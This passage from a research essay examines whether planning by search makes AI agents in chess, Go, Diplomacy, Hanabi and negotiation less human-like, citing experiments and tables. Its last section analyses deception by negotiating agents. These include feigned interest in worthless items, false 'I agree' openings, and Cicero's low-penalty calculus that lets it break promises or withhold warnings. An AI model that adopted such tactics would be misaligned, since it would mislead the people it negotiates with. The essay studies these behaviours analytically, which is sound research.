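| Maia1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The standard error is about 0.1 points or less, so the gain for Maia1100 is barely distinguishable from zero, while its loss at c = 0.5 is large. Maia1900 gains at most 1.1 points. That gain is larger than it sounds because, as *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) points out, even one player won't always make the same choice in the same position.

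Accuracy in every row rises and then falls, as the planning argument predicts, but playing strength was higher at c = 0.5 than at c = 2. Against the version without search, Maia1900 with search scored 88.0% at c = 2, 92.2% at c = 1 and 94.4% at c = 0.5. The Go model went from 87.6% at c = 2 to 96.4% at c = 0.5. Anyone who tunes such a system to win will go past the setting at which it most resembles people, since Maia1900's moves at c = 0.5 were less human than those it made without search. A designer can still get most of the strength without making the moves less human, because at c = 1 Maia1900 was 0.6 points more accurate than the version without search.

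Search can also improve the probabilities given to human moves, as well as the top choice. Jacob and colleagues computed these probabilities from the penalised objective instead of raw visit counts, because the search sometimes never tries the move the person played, which would make the log-likelihood minus infinity. Their figures imply that the geometric mean probability Maia1900 gave to the person's move rose from 23.7% without search to 24.2% at c = 2, then fell to 21.7% at c = 0.5.

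Jacob and colleagues attribute the same networks' poor results with search in 2020 to the Maia group's use of a standard engine's parameters, which are normally tuned for strength. That probably explains most of the problem, but it doesn't fit a more recent failure well. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) fine-tuned Maia-2, a later Maia model, to imitate particular players and then added 100 rollouts with c = 1.5. Average move accuracy dropped by 18.7%. Assuming the same scoring of wins and losses, those settings put λ at 0.15, almost exactly the anchor strength at which Maia1900 still gained from search and Maia1100 lost 1.6 points.

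The paper suggests that search explored more widely and so made behaviour more diverse, and it treats the drop in move accuracy as a sign that move accuracy is a poor measure of style. Other differences between the systems aside, I would expect exploration to matter less than that, because the searching version always played its most-visited move. The drop may come from the value function, or from the value the search assumes for a move it hasn't tried, a detail that Jacob and colleagues describe as often overlooked. Some programs count an untried move as a loss, and others use the running average for the position, sometimes minus an offset. With only 50 or 100 rollouts, most moves stay untried, so this choice can decide which ones the search tries.

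### Why stronger players' moves gain more

The best value of c falls from 5 for Maia1100 to 2 for Maia1900, and the benefit of search grows. This fits Jacob and colleagues' suggestion that stronger players plan more deeply. Search also helps more when people have longer to think, as expected if that suggestion is right. With the best c, search added 0.8 points to Maia1900's accuracy in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in games of fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move. For Maia1500, the gain rose from 0.2 points in three-minute games to 0.7 in ten-minute games. There were few slower games, so the individual figures are noisy, but the trend is fairly clear.

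Playing strength alone could also explain these results. Search improves a model's moves, and better moves are more like those of strong players, however those players found theirs. Even Stockfish at its greatest tested depth matches the moves of 1900-rated players 5 percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players, though it doesn't think like either group. Search also helped each Maia network more when the network was predicting the moves of players rated above those it had learned from. People also play better with more time to think, so the time-control result fits both explanations.

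Psychologists have argued for decades about how much strong chess players rely on calculation. Carlson recalls Adriaan de Groot's finding that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon's later view that masters are better mainly at seeing which moves deserve attention. On that view, search may be making up for patterns that a network has failed to learn, so its benefit should shrink as imitators improve. Some benefit should remain if strong players rely on calculations that a single pass through a network can't reproduce.

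### Allie: stronger play with almost the same moves

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested search against live opponents. Its system, Allie, learned from 91 million fast games on Lichess to predict a player's next move, how long the player would think about it, and who would win. One version of Allie uses the predicted thinking time to decide how much to search, running more rollouts where a person would pause and fewer where a person would reply at once, with an average of 50 per move. It also scales c with the square root of the number of rollouts, so extra search in a hard position improves the value estimates without weakening the human model's influence.

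The researchers collected 7,483 games in which 2,412 people played against several versions of Allie and a Maia baseline. They measured each system's skill gap, the difference between its performance rating and the average rating of its opponents.

| Version of Allie | Move-matching accuracy | Average skill gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
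| No search | 55.7% | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| 50 rollouts every move | 55.9% | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Rollouts matched to thinking time | 55.9% | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Search hardly changed how often Allie picked the human move, and the small improvement came from players rated about 2300 and above. But it raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated opponents by almost 400 rating points. Move-matching accuracy barely reflects this change because a few blunders can lose a game while hardly affecting an average over hundreds of thousands of positions. Search also made Allie slightly worse at matching the strength of 1100-rated players. It performed 96 points above their level with search, compared with 34 points without it.

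It is unknown whether players found the searching versions more human. In a survey after the games, 28.9% of participants strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, against 24.8% for Maia, but this compares two families of models, not versions with and without search. The written comments were mixed. A player rated 2038 complained that the version without search had lost a piece in a way that "seemed to come out of nowhere". Another, rated 2004, thought the thinking-time version was too willing to trade pieces when it was already behind, but added that this wouldn't have aroused suspicion in a normal game. All participants knew they were playing a bot.

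Better imitation has since improved accuracy more than search did here. Maia-3 doesn't look ahead, and Carlson notes that its 57.1% accuracy was on Allie's own test set.

### Matilda: engine search as evidence about people

Carlson uses a system called Matilda to test whether search still adds anything to that stronger imitator. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, and Stockfish evaluates each by searching up to 14 half-moves ahead. A small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities using Stockfish's scores. The network's adjustments start at zero, so Matilda initially reproduces Maia-3 exactly, and the network learns by predicting the moves people made.

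On fast ("blitz") games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. At 2500 to 2800, Matilda improved on Maia-3's prediction loss (the average of −log probability for the move played) by only about half a percent. Carlson ran Stockfish on blitz positions only for players rated 2800 or more, so we can't tell from the small gain below that rating whether search would help there. In slower games, where Carlson used Stockfish from 2500 up, the loss fell by 6.8% for players rated 2700 to 2800. Part of that drop may reflect Matilda's training on slower games, since Maia-3 learned only from blitz.

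Two versions of the small network give a cleaner comparison, because Carlson trained them on identical data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores cut prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those from 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% above 3000. Without the scores, the extra training on elite games improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent. This much extra data didn't substitute for search, which supports the planning explanation, though a larger imitator trained on far more elite games might narrow the gap.

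Engine use may also distort the results for elite online chess. Between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its terms. Carlson removed them, leaving 105 players in that test group, and the model improved for 91% of them. But any undetected cheats who remained would make engine evidence look like a good guide to human thought. The Go results make cheating a less likely explanation. Carlson repeated the comparison with KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and found that search evidence reduced prediction loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15, before such programs existed, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable. For strong amateurs the effect was about zero, but Carlson ran the amateur searches differently, so the contrast with professionals is less secure.

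In chess, engine evidence made predictions worse when the player didn't choose Stockfish's top move, which was just over half of the decisions. It improved predictions by 41% when the player did choose that move and Maia-3's top move would have lost at least the equivalent of a pawn. Some of this pattern is automatic, since any model that leans towards Stockfish will predict better when people play Stockfish's top move. The overall gain is better evidence because it includes the decisions where predictions got worse.

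Matilda uses a network trained on human moves to weight Stockfish's scores, rather than always playing the move Stockfish rates highest. If people tended to ignore a certain kind of strong move, the network would learn to give its score less weight. This is why deep search doesn't make Matilda worse at matching human moves. When Carlson gave an intermediate version of Matilda evaluations from searches 21 half-moves deep, the gain stayed the same for players rated 2800 to 3000 and grew by 1.9 percentage points above 3000. The result shows that a move's consequences help to predict expert choices, but not that an agent choosing by those consequences alone would behave like an expert.

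KataGo can play in a human style, using a method closer to piKL. Its developer, David Wu, released a network in 2024 that imitates Go players of a given rank or era, and KataGo can blend this network into its own search. Jacob and colleagues found that without a human model, KataGo's networks match people's moves only 35% to 43% of the time.

### How much search, and for which players

An anchor strength near 0.3, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, gave the best match to players rated around 1900 and to Go professionals. For players around 1100, the best value was about 0.7, but search then improved the match so little that leaving it out would do as well. These values come from tests of particular networks with human-trained value functions and 50 rollouts. Running 800 rollouts without raising c would make the anchor four times weaker and might well reproduce the 2020 result.

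Chess and Go are also the easiest case for search. People play to win, and the value function scores winning, so it leaves out almost nothing that guides their moves. Players also don't rely on their opponents to cooperate. In Diplomacy, where players do rely on each other, Jacob and colleagues found that search gave no clear gain in accuracy over imitation. Matching a grandmaster's moves is therefore no evidence about whether a planner would follow a norm such as keeping promises.

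To settle the question for board games, researchers could take one strong imitator and vary the number of rollouts and the anchor strength separately, with both a human-trained value function and an engine's. They would need to report log-likelihood and blunder rates at each rating and time control, because accuracy misses so much. If search helps because strong players calculate, the gain should persist as imitation improves and keep growing with thinking time. Zhang and colleagues propose the other missing experiment, a blind test in which players don't know whether their opponent is a person. Running it with search on in some games and off in others would show whether people notice the difference.

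## Does lookahead break the conventions that partners rely on?

Lookahead can break the conventions that partners rely on, mainly when the planner predicts its partners wrongly. Penalizing the planner for deviating from the imitation-learned policy repairs much of the damage. In simulated games of Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, a small penalty also raised scores. Tests with people are scarcer and less conclusive.

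### Why allies change the problem

A chess program can ignore what its opponent expects. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy avoids losing on average whatever the opponent does. A program can find such a strategy by playing against copies of itself, but this guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation.

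Several conventions for cooperating can be equally stable, such as keeping left or keeping right in a corridor. A planner that models its partners as copies of itself may settle on a different convention from the people around it, like the self-driving car at the four-way stop. A complex game may have many possible conventions, and people use only a few of them.

Diplomacy seems to be such a game. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that DORA, an agent trained without human data, easily beat human-trained agents when six of the seven players were copies of DORA, but did poorly when one copy played against six human-trained agents.

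Most of the research uses Diplomacy without messages, known as "no-press" or "gunboat". Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Players can hardly win without help, but they can ask for it or offer it only through their orders. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%.

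### How SearchBot chooses its orders

Gray and colleagues built a one-turn search agent called SearchBot. Its imitation-learned policy lists likely orders for every player. SearchBot scores these orders using short simulated continuations and a value network, then uses regret matching to look for an approximate equilibrium. The policy learned from players with above-average ratings in a collection of 46,148 online games.

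In regret matching, each player starts by picking among their candidates with equal probability. In every round, each player draws one candidate, and the search computes what each of the player's other candidates would have scored against the same six opposing draws. It adds the difference between that score and the player's average to a running total, the candidate's regret R(a). The probabilities for the next round are π(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ max(0, R(b)), or equal if no regret is positive. SearchBot draws its own orders from the last round's probabilities.

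Human data influences which candidate orders the search considers and how it scores them, but not the regret matching that chooses among them. Once a set of orders is a candidate, regret matching treats it the same whether people choose it half the time or one time in a hundred. The search also models the other six players as optimising this turn in the same way, then returning to the imitation policy on the next.

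Gray and colleagues report one search of the opening turn, when Turkey has an army in Smyrna. With Turkey's other two units making their usual moves, the imitator sends this army to Constantinople 61.7% of the time and to Armenia, on Russia's border, 25.3% of the time. After the search, the figures are 3.1% and 82.6%. The predicted scores are 12.8% for Constantinople and 13.8% for Armenia, so an advantage of one percentage point reversed the preference. Russia can't ask what the army is for, and an early move to Armenia looks like preparation for an attack.

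The simulation may understate the downside of such a move. Its imitator sees only the current board and the most recent orders, so a simulated Russia can't punish the move for long. Gray and colleagues noticed that in endgames, when one player is about to win and the others need to unite, SearchBot sometimes keeps attacking its would-be allies. They suggest the imitator's limited input as one reason.

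### SearchBot among people

SearchBot nevertheless did well with human players. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. An agent that constantly misread or offended its neighbours would have struggled to do this, though good tactics can make up for many missed signals.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games and found both good and bad signalling. In one, SearchBot played Russia and seemed to signal an alliance with Turkey successfully, which Goff called "impressive for an AI". It later alerted Turkey by building a fleet in Sevastopol, where an army would have been better. In another game, Goff blamed SearchBot's greed for letting a rival win, because it kept attacking Germany instead of helping to contain the leader.

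Games against other programs show how much a bot's forecast of the other players' moves matters. Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which chooses from the same kind of candidate list but expects the others to play like the imitator this turn instead of optimising. Against six imitators, where that forecast was exactly right, BRBot averaged 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%. A lone BRBot among six SearchBots averaged only 11.1%, while a lone SearchBot among six BRBots averaged 17.2%. People presumably fall between these two forecasts, since they follow habits but also look for better moves.

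### piKL-hedge: a penalty for every player

Jacob and colleagues designed an algorithm, piKL-hedge, that covers this middle ground. Each player i tries to maximise

U(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ·KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies and u is player i's expected score. This is the piKL objective again, except that the value of each action now depends on what six other players do, and all of them pay the penalty too.

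The algorithm handles this dependence by replaying the turn, as SearchBot does. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the probability of action a in round t is

πᵗ(a) ∝ exp[(Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + λ·log τ(a)) / (κₜ₋₁ + λ)].

Here Qᵗ⁻¹(a) is the average score that a would have earned against the other players' draws so far. The temperature κ shrinks over time, which keeps a few draws from affecting the policy too strongly in early rounds. Once κ reaches zero, the formula reduces to the piKL rule. With λ at zero, the algorithm becomes hedge, an older method similar to regret matching. The agent plays the average of its policies over all the rounds, and Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much that average can differ from the anchor.

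In this algorithm, λ controls both how closely the agent follows human habits and how closely it expects everyone else to. At λ = 0 the agent predicts that they will choose purely by score, while at a high λ it expects them to do what people usually do.

In Turkey's opening, if we consider only the two options above and hold their predicted scores fixed, the imitator picks Armenia 29% of the time. A planner picks it 31% of the time with λ = 0.1, 53% with λ = 0.01, and almost always with λ = 0.001. One turn rarely changes a player's expected score by much, so a value of λ that looks small can still keep the agent close to human play.

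### What the penalty did in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues compared three planners that share an imitator, a value network and a limit of 30 candidates per player. RMBot uses regret matching, HedgeBot uses hedge, and piKL-HedgeBot uses the penalised version of hedge. They measured how often each planner's top choice for a unit matched the human order in 226 games. They also measured each planner's average score over 700 games against six copies of the imitator.

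| Agent | Anchor strength λ | Score against six imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Infinite | 14.3% |
| piKL-HedgeBot | 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-HedgeBot | 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL-HedgeBot | 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL-HedgeBot | 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| piKL-HedgeBot | 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| HedgeBot | 0 | 46.5% |
| RMBot | 0 | 46.2% |

The standard errors are at most 1.7 points, and the imitator's own score follows from symmetry.

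At λ = 0.1, the planner predicted human orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much, or closer to 1.5 times according to the table. Unpenalised search predicted human orders much less accurately. The paper shows the accuracies only as points on a graph. In Jacob and colleagues' conference slides, the graph's axis runs from 40% to 52.5%, so the gap between the imitator and unpenalised search is probably no more than about 12 percentage points. At λ = 0.001, the planner was about 6 percentage points more accurate than unpenalised search, closing at least half of the gap, and its score was about 5 points higher according to the main text, or 6 according to the table.

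So a small penalty made the agent both stronger and more human-like. If the planner's predictions of the other players and its estimates of each position's value had been exact, a penalty could only have lowered its score. The penalty must therefore have corrected an error. It could have improved the predictions of the other players, or kept the agent from acting on small differences in unreliable value estimates, but these tests don't show which.

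The penalised planner also had an advantage because its opponents were copies of its own anchor policy. Jacob and colleagues ran a second test with a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some based on search, and filled all seven seats at random from the pool. At λ = 0.001, piKL-HedgeBot averaged 32.9% and RMBot 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. At λ = 0.1, where piKL-HedgeBot matched human orders best, it averaged 15.6% in a pool where RMBot averaged 36.8%.

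Search clearly beat imitation at predicting people's moves in chess and Go, but not in Diplomacy. Every search-based planner predicted highly rated players better than weak ones, as the planning argument would suggest, but the planner with λ = 0.1 only matched the imitator at every skill level. The highest λ in the table is 0.1, and the settings are a factor of ten apart, so a small gain at some higher value could have gone unnoticed. Calculation may also explain less of what people do in Diplomacy, where, unlike in chess, a player's best move can depend on whether another player feels betrayed.

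### Hanabi: a human-like partner isn't always the best one

Hanabi is a purely cooperative game, so it tests conventions more directly. In the two-player version, each player sees the other's five cards but not their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. To give a hint, a player uses up a shared token and points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Because tokens are scarce, good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. Two partners might agree that a hint picking out a single card means "play it".

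Jacob and colleagues trained an imitator on about 236,000 online Hanabi games and added search on top. For every legal move, the search repeatedly samples the agent's own hidden cards and plays each game to the end with both players following the imitator. The agent picks the move with the largest τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the imitator's probability of making the move, Q(a) is the move's average score in the simulated games, and a larger λ keeps the agent closer to the imitator. The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores run up to 25.

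| Anchor strength λ | Match with human moves | Team score, one player searching | Team score, both searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| Infinite (no search) | 63.6% | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The scores come from a version in which both players always take their top-rated move. At λ = 10, the planner matched human moves about as well as the imitator did, and a pair of these planners scored 22.0.

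When a single planner without a penalty was paired with the imitator, it matched human moves only a quarter of the time but raised the team's score by three points. It could choose unusual moves because it could accurately predict its partner's responses. A planner can therefore coordinate well with a human-like partner while behaving very unlike a person, as long as its model of the partner is right.

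When both players searched without a penalty, almost all of that gain disappeared. Each still assumed that the other was following the imitator, and so misread what the other's moves implied about the hidden cards. Part of the drop may come from the network that predicts those cards, which was trained on games between imitators and is probably less accurate after unusual moves. But Jacob and colleagues note that earlier work using exact calculations also found two searching players doing worse than one. A penalty of 0.5 reversed the effect, so that adding the second searcher improved the team's score. Both players then stayed close enough to the imitator for each other's assumptions to hold, while still correcting its worst mistakes.

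### Hanabi with human partners

A human partner differs from both the imitator and a copy of the planner. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes piKL3, an agent built in three stages to work with human partners.

The first stage improves the model of the partner. Two copies of the human-anchored search play 250,000 games, with values of λ spread around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent players of different skill. A new network learns to imitate those games. In self-play, it scores between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on the λ it is set to imitate, compared with 19.7 for the original imitator.

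In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains an agent to play well with that simulated partner. Ordinary reinforcement learning may find odd moves that make the simulated partner play slightly better but would confuse a person. Hu and colleagues therefore have the agent choose the move with the highest Q(a) + λ·log τ(a), with λ = 0.1. A move that people make a tenth as often as another must be worth 0.23 more points to be chosen over it.

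The third stage adds search during play to catch disasters in situations that training never covered. The search is anchored to the trained agent from the second stage rather than to the original imitator. With λ = 2, a move that the trained agent is ten times less likely to play than another must have an expected score 4.6 points higher to be preferred, so the search seldom overrides the agent unless a mistake would lose many points.

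Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a baseline that used no penalty or search and was trained to play well with the plain imitator. Each of 56 testers played one anonymous game with each agent and one with a human expert.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
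| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The difference between the two agents is well within the noise. The baseline scored 23.2 with its simulated partner, so some of its skill seems not to have carried over to play with people, although many of the testers were weaker players.

Experts did far better with one another than with either agent. Hu and colleagues explain that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, while the training games came from a website where few experts play. The experts also did badly with beginners, who presumably didn't know those conventions. An anchor policy ties an agent to the habits of whoever supplied the data, which its next partner may not share.

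In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the baseline (p = 0.097), and reached the perfect score in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the baseline (p = 0.058). These differences are suggestive at best. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three stages separately, so any advantage might come from the better partner model, the penalty during training or the search. The results therefore don't show whether adding search to a fixed agent helps or harms its cooperation with people.

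### Are human-likely candidates protection enough?

In Diplomacy, a turn often allows more than 10²⁰ sets of orders, and these planners consider only the 30 or so that are most likely under an imitation-learned policy. One could argue that this makes a penalty unnecessary, because the list already excludes anything truly alien. Such a list is equivalent to an infinite penalty on orders outside it and no penalty on those inside.

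Limiting search to likely actions may not preserve conventions, because conventions usually govern the choice between familiar options. A list of likely actions at a four-way stop, for example, would include both waiting and going. Turkey's two openings were both on SearchBot's list, but search still reversed which one it chose more often. RMBot, HedgeBot and piKL-HedgeBot all drew on the same candidates, so the list can't explain why piKL-HedgeBot, the penalised version, predicted people better. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly note that their planner's policy network proposes actions but "does not regularize the search thereafter".

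Limiting search to a list of moves may still help. Unpenalised search lowered accuracy by 38 points in Hanabi, where it considered every legal move, and probably by no more than about 12 in Diplomacy, where it considered only listed moves. But the games are too different for this comparison to be strong evidence. In Hanabi, several moves may be worth almost the same, so an unpenalised planner picks among them based on tiny differences in its estimates.

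Limiting search to a list of candidate orders can also hinder cooperation. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some endgames SearchBot's candidates included no orders that could stop another player from winning. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of units, so a list of the same length covers a smaller share of the orders an alliance might need.

To separate the two safeguards, researchers would have to vary them independently.

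| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only human-likely candidates | Diplomacy: accuracy well below the imitator's | Diplomacy: equals the imitator at λ = 0.1 |
| Wider choice of actions | Hanabi: 25.3%, against the imitator's 63.6% | Hanabi: equals the imitator at λ = 10 |

Neither game has results for all four cells. In Diplomacy, the missing tests need candidates that the imitator would not propose. Bakhtin and colleagues already have a method for finding them. It takes a promising set of orders, picks a spot on the map, gives random new orders to the player's units around it, and keeps the variation that does best against the other players' current policies. The imitator can assign a probability to any set of orders, so the penalty would still apply to the new candidates. If accuracy held up with the wider list and the penalty, the short list would only be saving computation. If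 accuracy fell, the short list would be helping to preserve it in a way that the penalty does not.

Hanabi research needs a simpler test, in which an unpenalised search considers only the imitator's top k moves. At k = 1 the agent purely imitates, and with every legal move allowed it is the planner that matched human moves 25.3% of the time. Researchers could then compare limiting the moves with adding a penalty, at settings that give the same team score, to see which keeps the agent closer to human play.

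Both experiments should hold the forecast of the other players fixed. In piKL-hedge, changing λ changes both that forecast and the agent's own behaviour. A later agent, Diplodocus, uses separate λ values for the two. The experiments would also need both human partners and a measure of accuracy, because the Hanabi planner that least resembled a person still improved its simulated partner's results.

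## Does lookahead make negotiators less honest?

The evidence doesn't settle whether lookahead makes negotiators less honest. The two best-known systems that plan ahead while talking to people both misled some of them, but the published tests don't show whether the underlying imitation-learned policies would have done so less often. The tests do show how lookahead can produce dishonesty and how designers can limit it.

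### The 2017 negotiation experiment

Lewis and colleagues paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 15 cents per dialogue to divide five to seven objects, with a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score. Each person saw only their own values for the objects. After ten turns, a pair could give up and score nothing.

An imitator trained on the resulting 5,808 dialogues learned to predict both speakers' words, so it could simulate a whole conversation. The researchers then tried to make it a better negotiator in two ways, separately and together. The first, rollouts, left the network unchanged and chose the best of 10 drafts by simulating five conversations for each. The second, reinforcement learning, changed the network through practice negotiations with a fixed copy of the original imitator.

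The researchers measured how human each system's choices were using 2,083 different messages that people had written. Each system ranked these as possible next messages in a real conversation, and the researchers recorded the rank of the message the person actually sent. A lower average rank means a closer match to people.

| System | Average rank of the real message | Deals with the simulated partner | Deals with people | Score with people | Human partner's score |
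|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 521.8 | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 517.6 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rollouts | 844.1 | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Both | 859.8 | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

If the messages were ranked at random, the real message would rank about 1,042nd on average. Rollouts therefore removed about 62% of the imitator's advantage over chance. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed the rank.

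The rank shows that rollouts changed which messages the system preferred, but not whether those messages were less honest. Lewis and colleagues point out that a departure from human language may reflect a different strategy, but some of it may also be noise. Two polite ways of asking for the hats should earn about the same number of points, so a few simulated conversations could easily rank them in the wrong order.

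### Why the planners were stubborn

Every change to the imitator produced more deals with the simulated partner and fewer with people. The combined system averaged 8.3 points against the simulated partner but only 4.6 with people, slightly less than plain imitation. It still got good terms when a person agreed, averaging 8.0 points per deal, but its overall score with people was low because 43% of those negotiations ended without a deal.

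The simulated partner was the original imitator, which gave in too easily. Repeating a demand is a sensible plan against a partner that is likely to accept it eventually, and the systems that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The combined system's conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitator, and many people preferred to walk away with nothing rather than agree.

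In this experiment, looking ahead with rollouts barely affected the pair's combined score, even with a poor model of the partner, but using reinforcement learning against that model left both worse off. A rollout negotiator and its human partner earned 10.6 points in total, about the same as the 10.5 for the imitator and its partner. The total fell to 9.3 with reinforcement learning and 8.8 with both methods.

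### Feigned interest and false agreement

Lewis and colleagues also report "numerous cases" in which their models bargained for something worthless to them as if it had value, and later gave it up as a concession. In the example they print, each of the two hats is worth 5 points to the combined system, and the four books and the ball are worth nothing to it. The system first offers the ball in return for everything else. When the person refuses, it asks for just the hats and lets the person have the rest. It scores 10 out of 10 and the person scores 6.

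The researchers conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive", but they don't show that lookahead was responsible. The printed example comes from the system that used both rollouts and reinforcement learning. The paper gives no count of such cases for any of the four systems, or for people, who may well have used the same trick in the training dialogues. A model that gave too little weight to its own item values would also ask for books it didn't need, producing the same kind of conversation.

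Another habit of the combined system better shows how lookahead can mislead. It would start a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the training data, messages that begin with "I agree" usually come near the end of a negotiation, and the other person rarely objects. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model therefore learned that this opening would help get its offer accepted. The imitator treated a sign of agreement as a cause of it, and a planner that tests messages on the imitator will exploit that error.

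*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar mistake in the work on Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with messages. In one position, an imitator gives a probability of about 94% that England will ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England has agreed to nothing. The imitator now gives Belgium a probability of 85%, because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement. A planner that used this imitator as its only model of other players would rate false thanks as extremely effective. Cicero instead predicts other players with piKL, which also takes into account whether a move would benefit the player making it.

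### How Cicero's designers built in honesty

Cicero's language model learned from almost 13 million messages in 40,408 online games. To keep it from copying the players' lies, Bakhtin and colleagues labelled each message with the moves it seemed to promise, which they call the message's intent.

To create the labels, the researchers trained a separate model to predict players' moves from their conversations, leaving out turns in which someone had probably lied. To find those turns, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that point, added a made-up exchange in which both players confirmed their orders, and used the model to predict the moves. On 194 messages they labelled by hand, the predictions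 included the stated moves 97% of the time.

If a player promised to support an attack on Norway and then broke the promise, the label would still probably show the player supporting the attack. The language model therefore learned how people talk about supporting an attack, even from players who didn't intend to do so. During a game, the planner gives the language model the move Cicero currently intends to make, and the model writes a message to fit that move.

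In the Cicero paper, expert players judged messages written for 126 situations. They found that 93% of the messages fitted the agent's plan when the language model received the intent, compared with 83% when it saw the game but not the intent. This is the paper's closest thing to an honesty test, and it goes against the idea that planning must make speech less honest, since connecting the messages to the planner made them more accurate. But the test covers only whether a message fitted the plan at that moment, not whether Cicero later carried the plan out.

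Cicero also checks each draft message with a model that predicts moves from conversation, and discards the message if it would make Cicero's intended move look noticeably less likely. In a test, this filter caught 13 of the 20 messages that contradicted the plan.

### Where search could undo that honesty

Search can still make Cicero less open. When Cicero plans an attack, an accurate message could warn the victim. A second filter is designed to stop Cicero from giving away damaging information, which makes such a warning less likely. The filter estimates how each of eight draft messages would change the recipient's moves, and what Cicero would then score. If the drafts differ enough, it discards the worst three and Cicero sends one of the others at random. The designers set the filter to act about 15% of the time.

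This search is much weaker than the one in the 2017 negotiator, which always sent the highest-scoring of its 10 drafts. Cicero only avoids the messages that would hurt it most. When it suggests moves to other players, though, it proposes whichever plausible move would help Cicero most. Human negotiators do the same, and doing so involves no false statement.

Broken promises are more likely to come from Cicero's final choice of orders. Cicero picks the action a with the highest value of

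u(a) + λ·log τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is the predicted score and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose the action given the board and the conversation. Going back on a promise usually makes an action less likely under τ, so it carries a penalty. But with such a small λ, the penalty is low. Suppose that, after a certain conversation, people would keep their word 60% of the time and attack 2% of the time. The attack is 30 times less likely, so the difference in penalty is 0.003·log 30, or about 0.01. Cicero would attack if doing so raised its expected score by just over one percentage point. Even if the attack were 1,000 times less likely than the promised move, a gain of 2.1 points would be enough. The average player's score is 14.3%.

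The designers used a weaker anchor for Cicero's own moves than for its predictions of other players, so that it could choose better moves than a person would. As a result, Cicero predicts that other players will stick more closely to what their conversations imply than it does when choosing its own moves.

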